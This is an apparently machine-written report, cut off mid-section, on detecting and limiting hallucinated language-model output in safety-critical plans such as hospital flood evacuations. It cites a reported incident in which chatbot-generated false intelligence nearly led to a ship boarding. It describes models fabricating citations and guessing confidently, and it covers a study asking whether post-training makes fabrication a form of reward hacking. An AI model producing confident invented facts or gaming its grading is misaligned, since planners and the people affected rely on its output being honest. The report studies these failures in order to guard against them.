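# Detecting and limiting hallucinated language model output in safety-critical planning

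## What a hallucinated output is and how it reaches a plan

Organisations now use language models, which are computer programs that generate text, to draft evacuation plans, hazard analyses, treatment plans and military intelligence. Some of the text is false or invented, which is usually called hallucination, and it reads as fluently as the rest. In safety-critical planning a mistake can injure or kill people, so anyone who uses a model for it needs a way to find the false parts before acting on them, and some idea of how many remain.

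### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an error of this kind. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's account of the CNN report, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked an AI chatbot to analyse the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on open-source material and secret signals intelligence, and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes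 that this familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces CNN text in which four people describe plans to intercept the vessel. Two of them say armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and another source say military aircraft were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

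This account relies entirely on CNN's unnamed sources. Schuler reports that the Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story reports that they declined to comment. Neither cites an official confirming the episode. CNN also could not establish what the ship was actually carrying. The chatbot may have invented the components, misread a line of the manifest, or repeated something false in the intercepted signals, and each of those errors needs a different remedy. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, which is a reasonable interpretation but has not been confirmed. The article also cites CNN's sources as saying that comparable errors had happened before and that the services have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection.

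### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one (decoding settings such as temperature govern the pick), adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of many small steps:

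p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose a language model is drafting a flood plan and has written "The hospital's emergency generator stands on the". "Roof" and "ground" both get a fair probability, because generators stand in both places in the model's training text. If neither the prompt nor the training text settles where this particular generator is, the software still picks a token, and the sentence reads as fluently as a true one. No step in this process looks up the generator's location. Developers can add a step that retrieves passages from approved documents and puts them in the prompt, but the model still uses the same process to generate text from those passages.

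*A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes how developers build the model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Developers then fine-tune it to be helpful and follow instructions, typically through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they rate highly.

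*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes hallucination to what pre-training fits the model to and how developers grade the resulting model. It argues against blaming word-by-word generation for everything, since people also speak one word at a time.

### Why training and grading reward a confident guess

The argument about pre-training starts from a generous assumption, that the training text contains no errors at all. Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Now set an easier task than writing: sort a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, into the two groups. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible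 errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the gap between the share of the model's output that clears the threshold and the share of the training text that does, and pre-training tends to make it small. The factor of two arises partly because a false statement above the threshold has a weight of only 1/(2|E|) in the sorting test but makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output. So when both terms are small, a model that separates true from false badly must also generate falsehoods.

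Language models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes, because spelling and grammar follow patterns. They are more likely to hallucinate facts that follow no pattern and appear rarely in the training text, such as birthdays. In a simplified setting, the share of hallucinations in a pre-trained model is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once in the training text, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities cause little trouble because they appear often. A hospital plan is full of facts that are more like birthdays, such as where the generator stands, what the east lift can carry and which contractor supplies the ambulances. Many of these will never have been in the training text.

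The bound does not explain every hallucination. Models have been notorious for inventing references, even though publications are usually mentioned several times in the training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens because a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles.

Later training removes many of these errors. The 2026 paper, a revised version in *Nature*, attributes the rest to how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Only one of the ten influential evaluations that the paper examines gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit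 is minimal. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer, made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues also show how this scoring discourages developers from adopting a remedy. They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and withhold its answer when the two disagreed. Wrong answers fell, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who chooses by accuracy would reject the safeguard. If each wrong answer loses a point, the same safeguard raises the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

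If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and a blank scores zero, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L): 50% for a penalty of one, 75% for three, 90% for nine. When the prompt stated penalties of three or nine, all four leading models in the experiment scored below zero, which is worse than leaving every question blank. The experiment used trivia questions and models from late 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to a flood plan drafted today. Measured rates also vary enormously: in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models gave made-up answers about invented species between 0.5% and 92% of the time. But high penalties for wrong answers do fit planning, because a wrong lift capacity does far more harm than a blank.

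Human raters may add to the pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that training passes this preference on to the model. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested part of this account on twelve saved versions of open models, taken before and after post-training, the stage that follows pre-training. Across 900 questions, fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained versions but reduced it in the three original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate should be strongest, but it was not, and models simply following the request for citations could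 produce the same numbers. The paper's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because a proof would require changing the reward during training.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models moderate credit for "I don't know" and measured wrong answers rather than fake citations. Wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is decent support for the incentive account. Naboulsi's result is more immediately useful to someone drafting a plan, because it means that adding "cite your sources" to a prompt is no safeguard and may add false references to the draft.

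Researchers disagree on whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on all inputs, while OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that it is not inevitable because a model can abstain. Much of the disagreement comes from how hallucination is defined. The proof counts any departure from the true answer as hallucination, including "I don't know".

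### Hallucinated output and three things people confuse with it

Definitions also differ in other sources. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in the lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, define a hallucination as false information that a language model outputs. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* includes logical inconsistency, and another common definition covers any text not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool the figures from those sources, partly because they defined the term differently.

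In this report, hallucinated output means content that a model presents as fact or as a sound step although it is false, invented or without basis. The definition includes steps because plans also contain instructions, which are neither true nor false. For example, "Move ventilated patients by the east lift" is hallucinated output if the building has no east lift.

The other terms depend on the reference set, which is the approved and dated documents and data that people or software check the output against. An unsupported statement is one that the reference set does not back, whether or not it is true. An omission is something the plan needs but lacks. The examples below and their figures are invented. In them, a model has drafted a flood evacuation plan for a riverside hospital, and the plan contains 200 checkable statements.

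| Kind of error | Example from the flood plan | Result of a check against the reference set | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated output | "The emergency generator stands on the roof." The site drawings show it in the basement. | The check should flag a contradiction. | Correct the statement and everything that depends on it. |
| True but unsupported statement | "The north car park floods before the main entrance." It does, but no document records the fact. | The check should flag missing support. | Find evidence and add it to the reference set, or remove the statement. |
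| Faithful copy of a wrong source | "Intensive care has 12 beds." The bed register gives 12, but the ward now has 16. | The statement passes. | Correct the register. |
| Omission | The plan leaves out the dialysis patients. | There is no statement to check. | Compare the plan with a list of what it must contain. |

The top two rows of the table can overlap. If the documents contain nothing about the car park and the model guessed, the sentence is both unsupported and hallucinated, even if it happens to be true. A checker who sees only the text cannot tell a lucky guess from sound knowledge, but does not need to, because the statement stays unresolved until someone finds support for it or deletes it. The bed count and the missing dialysis patients are more dangerous in one respect, because even a flawless check of all 200 statements would catch neither.

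### What makes a plan different from an answer

A wrong number in a plan can cause more errors than one in a single chatbot answer, because other parts of the plan use it as a premise. Suppose a draft evacuation plan says that a hospital's east ramp floods at a river height of 4.2 metres, when the true figure is 3.6. The ambulances use the ramp, the order in which wards leave depends on the ambulances, and the staff rota depends on that order. If the plan contains 200 statements and 14 others depend on this one, only 0.5% of the statements are false premises, but 15 need rework and the evacuation may fail. Those 14 may all follow correctly from the wrong height, so a reviewer who checks only whether the steps are consistent with each other will miss the error.

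This gets worse because models generate each token based on the text before it. Once the draft contains 4.2 metres, the model tends to produce later steps that are consistent with that figure. Kalai and colleagues mention this "snowballing" among the causes that earlier work identified.

The cases also differ in timing. A flood plan can go untested for years until a flood occurs. In the ship case, aircraft were in the air before anyone had rechecked the underlying intelligence, and harm could have occurred before that check. The danger was greater because the officers who prepared the boarding were working from a formatted report and apparently learned only late that AI had helped to produce it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without verifying it, is a known hazard for reviewers, but a warning about it cannot help readers who do not know that a machine was involved.

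### The safeguards in working order

1. Define the errors that matter for this plan, and decide how many of each kind are tolerable.
2. Choose the reference set, and make the model work from it.
3. Check each statement against the reference set.
4. Check each proposed action with rules, simulation and repeated sampling, which means generating the same output several times and comparing the results.
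5. Keep a run record for every generation: the model version, prompt, settings, inputs and output. This has to start with the first draft.
6. Give the plan to expert reviewers, and organise their work so that they do more than approve what looks finished.
7. Plant seeded errors, known mistakes that show how much the checks and the reviewers miss, and use the result to decide whether to use the plan.

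## Which errors appear in generated plans and how many are tolerable

The people responsible for a plan should decide what counts as an error before anyone checks the draft. If they wait until a checker has found a dozen mistakes and the plan is due the next day, they may talk themselves into tolerating most of them. For each statement, they should decide what kind of content it is, because that determines how an error in it will be discovered, and how much harm an error could do.

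### Sorting content by type and severity

The table uses invented examples from the hospital flood plan.

| Content | A severe error | How easily the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the situation | "The oxygen supply for intensive care is on the first floor." It is in the basement, which will flood. | Only to someone who knows the building or opens the site drawings. |
| Cited rules and sources | The plan cites a fire regulation as allowing staff to lock the stairwell doors. The regulation forbids it. | An invented regulation shows as soon as someone looks it up. A real one with invented content shows only to someone who reads the clause. |
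| Quantities | The plan gives 50 mg of a sedative for transport. The right dose is 5 mg. | Poorly, because a wrong number looks just like a right one. Checks on units and ranges catch gross errors. |
| Proposed actions | Staff cut the power to the lifts before they move the ventilated patients. | When someone goes through the steps in order. Each step can look sensible alone. |
| Missing items | The plan provides no portable oxygen for patients on the move. | Only when someone compares the plan with a list of required contents. |

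*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of models that act through software tools, describes how a model can go wrong when it splits a goal into smaller ones. It can leave one out, add one unrelated to the task, or put them in the wrong order. Even an unnecessary step can do harm in an evacuation, because it takes nurses away from other work.

Each statement also needs a severity class, because errors in the same type of content can differ in severity. A wrong quantity may be a drug dose or the number of printed copies of the plan. Three classes are enough for the flood plan. An error is critical if it could kill or seriously injure someone before anybody is likely to notice it. It is major if it would delay the evacuation or send people to the wrong place, but staff could recover. Any other error, such as a wrong job title, is minor. A premise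 takes the class of the most serious statement that depends on it. For example, the height at which the east ramp floods is critical because the ambulance routes depend on it.

### Error rates in planning tasks

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (Lei, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which researchers prompted models to write evacuation advice and disaster-response plans. However, most measured error rates come from parts of the planning work rather than whole plans.

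One such piece is hazard analysis with STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. STPA is based on the idea that accidents can happen even when no component has failed, because the parts of a system interact unsafely. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a model of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback coming up. Next they check each command for four ways it could be unsafe: nobody gives it, somebody gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or out of order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally they write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe case could come about.

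In the flood plan, one command is the site manager's order to evacuate intensive care. The command is unsafe if the manager never gives it, sends patients down a flooded ramp, gives it after the lifts have lost power, or calls off the evacuation while patients are still on the ward. A system with 20 commands can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, so engineers have good reason to want a model to draft the analysis.

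Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios for an aircraft's wheel brakes. They gave it the brakes' control diagram, losses, hazards and some worked examples. Annotators who knew STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. They judged 49 of the loss scenarios correct and useful, and none incorrect. Two earlier evaluations cited in the paper had found about half or less of a model's STPA output correct.

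The 98% for loss scenarios is too high. The prompt included hazards that the STPA handbook had taken from other systems, such as a satellite that fails to collect data, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned such hazards. The annotators still called all 22 correct and useful. STPA does allow a scenario to link to a hazard without linking to a particular command, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues point out, but hazards from other systems are still irrelevant to an aircraft's wheel brakes. An engineer who wanted scenarios for the aircraft would keep 27 of the 50. The handbook is also public, so GPT-4o's training data may have included the example. Finally, the test did not measure how many unsafe control actions the model missed, which may matter more in a hazard analysis than the five it got wrong.

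The evidence on treatment planning is thinner, but it does include omissions. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* describes a 2025 comparison of eight AI systems on four clinical pharmacy scenarios. Three quarters of the systems missed contraindications, which are conditions that make a drug unsafe for a particular patient. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected that a patient's sex did not fit the diagnosis. Four scenarios are too few to give a reliable rate, and better models have since replaced these. The comparison still shows why omissions need their own category, because a plan can describe a drug accurately and yet give it to a patient who must not take it. Another study in the same review attributes more than 64% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. If planning is similar, many errors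 will remain even with better source documents.

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test of action sequences, in which 14 models were given 233 disaster-response tasks. Each task takes one to nine steps and requires a model to choose from 26 software tools, such as a rainfall forecaster and a flood-depth predictor, put the chosen tools in order, and pass the right output from each to the next. A plan passed only if every tool, input and link exactly matched an expert-verified solution.

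The best result was 73.39%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with a prompting method that searches through several candidate plans. GPT-5.4 reached 65.67% at best, and the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, 28.33%. Much of the error came from task length. Gemini was nearly perfect on single-step tasks but scored only 53% to 61% on four-step ones. If the four steps failed independently, Gemini would be getting each one right 85% to 88% of the time, well below its single-step score. A good part of the error therefore seems to come from combining steps.

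Chen and colleagues also located the first mistake in each of 8,523 failed plans. With four of the five prompting methods, at least half of the failures began with the wrong tool, often one whose description sounded right. About 30% began with a wrong input or output, 11% to 16% with an invented extra step, and 1% to 2% with stopping early. With the fifth method, in which the model judges its own half-finished plans, half of the first mistakes were wrong inputs or outputs and 11% were early stops.

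These scores are a good reason to spend more time checking a nine-step evacuation sequence than nine separate facts. They don't predict how accurate the flood plan will be, because the tasks involve chaining image-analysis and prediction software, and exact match marks a plan wrong for a harmless extra step as well as for a fatal one.

### Rates for current models, with and without documents

Published hallucination rates for 2026 run from about 1% to well over half, partly because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields that include health, law and engineering. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 therefore has a rate of 25% (10 out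 of 40), although only 10% of its responses were false. The lowest rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

Refusals can also reverse a model's ranking. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often five models invent the names of software packages. Of the packages GPT-5.4-mini mentioned, 5.02% were invented, the highest rate of the five, yet only 2.15% of its responses contained an invented package, the lowest rate. The rate per response was low mainly because the model refused almost a third of the prompts.

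Developers' own figures are harder still to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch page, gives a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later changed back. OpenAI attributed such changes to fixes and ordinary noise between runs. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation for the model does not give the number of test items, so outsiders cannot work out how much noise to expect.

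*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful test of the effect of documents. It asked models difficult questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, followed each with two further questions, and told the models to cite sources. Outside programming, it counted a claim as hallucinated if the source did not exist or did not support it, which is close to what the previous section called an unsupported statement. With web search, the average hallucination rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking. On medical guidelines, the subject closest to a treatment plan, the rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% for Claude and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT.

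Search helped models find real sources much more than it helped them report those sources correctly. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still had content that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2-thinking, 51.6% did. A reviewer who only confirms that the cited documents exist would therefore miss most of the errors. These figures contain some error because a language model judged the claims. It agreed with human annotators on content 87.9% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The tests also used the open web, which is a poor stand-in for a small, approved reference set.

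The questions were deliberately hard. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models reach hallucination rates of around 1% without any search on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics. Facts about a single hospital rarely appear in training text, so they are closer to the hard questions.

Many commonly cited rates are older than these. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of questions about US federal court cases, a range still quoted in discussions of AI in law. On the legal questions in *HALLUHARD*, the two models with web search scored 33.0% and 35.6%. The questions differ, so the gap does not measure progress exactly, but the 2024 range is too old to use for current models. Vectara, which ranks models by how faithfully they summarise articles, has moved to a harder set of articles, so the low scores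 from its old ranking are also out of date. When Artificial Analysis updated its test in October 2026, it removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores even though no model had got worse.

Not every error rate has improved. The best model in the original 2024 package-name test invented 3.59% of the names it mentioned, and the best in the 2026 test invented 3.63%. The 2026 test did not include that year's strongest models, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a newer model has fixed a particular kind of error.

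### What 200 statements do to a small error rate

Suppose that the flood plan's 200 statements each have a 1% chance of being wrong. This figure is illustrative and, given the rates above, optimistic for facts about one building. If errors are independent, the chance that a plan with n statements contains none is

P(no errors) = (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance that any one statement is wrong. For 200 statements at 1%, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The plan will contain two errors on average, and about one plan in twenty will contain five or more. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of a clean plan rises to 82%. For a 95% chance, p must satisfy

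p = 1 − 0.95^(1/200) ≈ 0.026%

or roughly one wrong statement in 3,900.

This is why the same model can look much more reliable when errors are counted per statement than per document. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, which summarises an OpenAI document, reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect but 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. Those responses were ordinary chatbot answers, most of them much shorter than a 200-statement plan.

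Errors in a plan are rarely independent, because a model tends to build on its own earlier mistakes. In *HALLUHARD*, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. The hallucination rate rose from turn to turn on legal questions but fell on programming questions, because these became narrower. The first mistake can also come from the planner. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* warns that a model may accept a user's mistaken legal premise and build its whole answer on it.

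The odds change if errors depend on one another. Suppose the 200 statements fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group rests on one premise that has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the premise is wrong, so are all ten statements. The average is still two wrong statements per plan, but 82% of plans (0.99²⁰) would have none, and the rest would average about 11. A team that checked three or four drafts might find no errors and conclude that the model was reliable, even though nearly one draft in five would have a whole part of the evacuation wrong.

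A planner who wants a 95% chance that a 200-statement plan contains no wrong statements can aim for an error rate of 0.025% per statement, without knowing how the errors depend on each other. The chance that at least one statement is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 5% at that rate. If errors cluster, a higher rate may be enough, but the planner would need evidence of the clustering before relying on it.

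### Writing the acceptance limits

Nobody will get all 200 statements in a plan down to one error in 4,000, and most of them don't need to be that accurate. A single percentage is also the wrong kind of limit, because a plan with one wrong drug dose is 99.5% accurate, the same as a plan with one wrong job title. Weighting errors by severity and adding them up only partly solves this, since a plan with a wrong dose can still pass if the rest of it scores well enough.

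Separate limits for each class avoid this. Suppose the flood plan has 30 critical, 70 major and 100 minor statements. These numbers and the limits are invented, and a real hospital would have to choose its own limits.

| Class | Statements | Limit | Highest error rate per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 30 | At least a 99% chance that none is wrong | 0.033% |
| Major | 70 | At least a 90% chance that none is wrong | 0.14% |
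| Minor | 100 | Two errors on average | 2% |

The rates for the first two classes are the tolerated chance of an error divided by the number of statements, so they hold whether or not the errors are independent. Together, the limits allow about 2.1 errors per plan, almost the same as a flat 1% limit. With separate limits, the hospital accepts more wrong job titles but gets far fewer wrong doses. The chance of at least one critical error is at most 1%, compared with 26% under the flat limit if errors are independent.

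A hospital cannot measure a rate of 0.033% from 30 statements. The written limit for critical content therefore has to be a condition on every statement, with the rate as the reason for it. It could read as follows:

- A named member of staff has checked each critical statement against its source. One that nobody can confirm counts as wrong.
- If a check finds a critical error, the plan goes back for correction, and staff recheck everything that depends on the wrong statement.
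- No known major error remains when the hospital approves the plan.
- Up to four known minor errors may remain, and the plan lists them.
- Every item on the list of required contents is present. A missing critical item counts as a critical error.

The last condition must be separate because a missing item is not among the 200 statements, so a percentage of them can't account for it. Rejecting a document for a single serious falsehood also has a precedent in model testing. Artificial Analysis, in its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

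Staff should assign the severity classes themselves. Raeisdanaei and colleagues, who are otherwise optimistic about using models for hazard analysis, doubt that a model can reason reliably about severity. A pharmacist should classify statements about doses, and an engineer should classify those about lifts and generators. If two people disagree, the statement should go into the higher class. Staff should also agree on what counts as one statement. "The east lift holds two beds and runs on emergency power" contains two statements, and a team that counts it as one will undercount the possible errors.

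The limits also determine how effective the later checks must be. If 1% of the critical statements in a draft are wrong, the checks must find and correct about 97% of those errors to reduce the rate to 0.033%.

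## Choosing the reference documents and making the model work from them

The hospital has to choose the reference documents for the flood plan before the model writes anything. The model drafts from this set and the checkers compare the draft with it, so the model can repeat a mistake in the set and the checkers can miss it.

### Building the reference set

A document qualifies as a reference if it applies to this hospital, is in force, and has an owner who can correct it. Drafts and forwarded emails don't qualify. Text written by a model doesn't either until someone has confirmed it, because if a hallucination were filed as a reference, the same error in later output would look correct when checked against it. The person who approves a document should be the one most likely to notice errors in it. The entries below are invented.

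| Document | Who approves it | Version | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site drawings | Facilities manager | Revision 7, March 2026 | After any building work |
| Bed register | Head of nursing | 1 December 2026 | Every week |
| Flood levels for ramps and car parks | Flood engineer | Second edition, 2024 | After each flood or survey |
| Drug protocol for patient transfers | Chief pharmacist | 4.1, June 2026 | June 2027 |
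| Fire regulation | Safety officer | In force since January 2025 | When an amendment appears |

Even authoritative sets contain old documents. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists ten cancer guidelines with their versions, dated from June 2020 to May 2025. An old guideline may still be right, but the approver can use the dates to decide which guidelines to check for a replacement.

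The date on which a rule takes effect matters as much as its publication date. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a system that answered questions about building regulations. With the two larger document collections, it presented a future rule as current for one in five questions about dates. It answered correctly when asked outright whether a provision was in force. The test had only 11 answered questions, but it takes little effort to fix the problem by writing the start date into every passage and telling the model to repeat it.

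A search can also find a document but miss the later one that cancels it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) explains that a question about a drug's approval closely resembles the approval notice, while the recall notice uses different words. In a collection of 2,300 software documents, a search for a security flaw ranked the note announcing its fix 420th. Whoever files a new document therefore has to link it to the one it replaces. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) distinguishes marking a record invalid from checking that it is still current when it is read. The hospital needs to do both, most simply by removing expired documents from the search index.

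The reference documents also need one convention for units and abbreviations. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) points out that "OD" means once daily in Britain but the right eye in North America.

### When two sources conflict

The right response to a conflict depends on why the sources disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had annotators sort the search results for 458 questions by type of conflict. A good answer used the newer source when another was out of date, ignored false sources, reported both positions when experts disagreed, and combined sources that described different cases. Models often got the facts right but handled the disagreement badly. Asking them to reason about the type of conflict helped substantially but left plenty of room for improvement. In *Contradictions in Context*,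 Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five models research abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and found that contradictory abstracts made their answers about medicines less accurate.

The hospital can settle many conflicts between documents in advance by ranking them: law above hospital policy, policy above ward notes, and within each rank the latest version in force. It should not rank them by the order in which they are retrieved. One of the prompts in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tells the model to prefer documents retrieved later in the conversation, but a system can easily retrieve a 2019 regulation after a 2026 one.

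Ranking the documents can't establish a physical fact. If one document gives the east ramp's flood level as 4.2 metres and another gives it as 3.6, someone has to measure the level, and until then the plan should assume 3.6. When documents conflict on a critical statement, the model should show both passages and leave the decision to the people who own the documents.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval from the reference set, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), takes several steps. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings of a system built on a 156-page German guideline for mouth cancer, so that system is a good worked example.

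Software first splits the document into chunks. Vollmer and colleagues used chunks of about 400 tokens that followed the guideline's structure, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 64 tokens. A bad split can separate "use the east ramp" from "only below 3.6 metres". Tables can also cause errors. In *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025) traced some wrong answers about stroke guidelines to tables that had become unreadable.

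The system then searches in two ways. One model turns each chunk and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the software ranks chunks by how similar the lists are. A keyword search produces a second ranking. The software merges the two:

score = 1/(60 + rank by meaning) + 1/(60 + rank by keywords)

A passage ranked second in both rankings scores 0.0323, slightly more than the 0.0318 for one ranked first and fifth. Another model then compares the question with each of the top 20 passages, and the best five go into the prompt. Keyword search is worth including because, in Vach and colleagues' test, it found the right passage for 82.0% of questions, against 78.4% for the best search by meaning and 34.1% for the worst. However, a model had written those questions from the passages, which probably favoured keyword search.

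Next, the system should judge whether the passages are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if they contain the information for a plausible, definite answer. Passages that are incomplete or contradict each other fail this test, but sufficient passages can still be false. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, applied the test to 115 difficult examples with 93% accuracy. It needed only the question and the passages, so a system can run the test before the model writes anything.

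The planner also has to specify in the prompt whether the model should follow the documents when they conflict with what it learned in training. *RAG-Stress* (2026) contrasts a strict instruction to treat the documents as the primary source of truth, even if they look mistaken, with a soft one that lets the model prefer well-known facts. The strict instruction is better for a flood plan because every statement needs a source. The planner can separately ask the model to list passages in the documents that look wrong.

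Finally, each statement gets a pointer to a document, version and passage. Software should accept only pointers to passages that the system retrieved. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that 11.1% of GPT-4o's references came from outside the retrieved passages, and some could not be traced to any real publication. Even a valid pointer is only weak evidence that the passage supports the statement. In the same study, only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited contained information the answer needed.

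### Whole documents and word-for-word quotation

A planner can also give the model whole documents. This avoids losing text through splitting or searching and keeps each condition next to its rule, so it is the simpler choice for a short document such as a ten-page drug protocol. But models can overlook things in long inputs. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents neglected written instructions as their sessions grew longer.

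Models can also misreport a source they have been given in full. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), models summarized complete abstracts of cancer papers, and 9.6% of the facts in their summaries had no support in the abstract. The models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

If the model must quote its sources, software can check each quotation by searching the document for the exact words. Quoting also prevents a paraphrase from dropping the "only" in "only below 3.6 metres". It works well for doses, load limits and legal duties, but poorly for an evacuation sequence, which combines several documents. An accurate quotation may also come from the wrong section. For the flood plan, it would be sensible to require quotations for the facts behind the 30 critical statements, supply short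 documents whole, and use retrieval for the rest.

Another option is to fine-tune a model on the documents. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, fine-tuning lowered an average hallucination score from 2.3 to 1.3, about the same as the 1.4 reached with retrieval. But fine-tuning alone provides no passage to check the output against, and replacing an expired rule would require retraining the model.

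### How far sources lower the error rate

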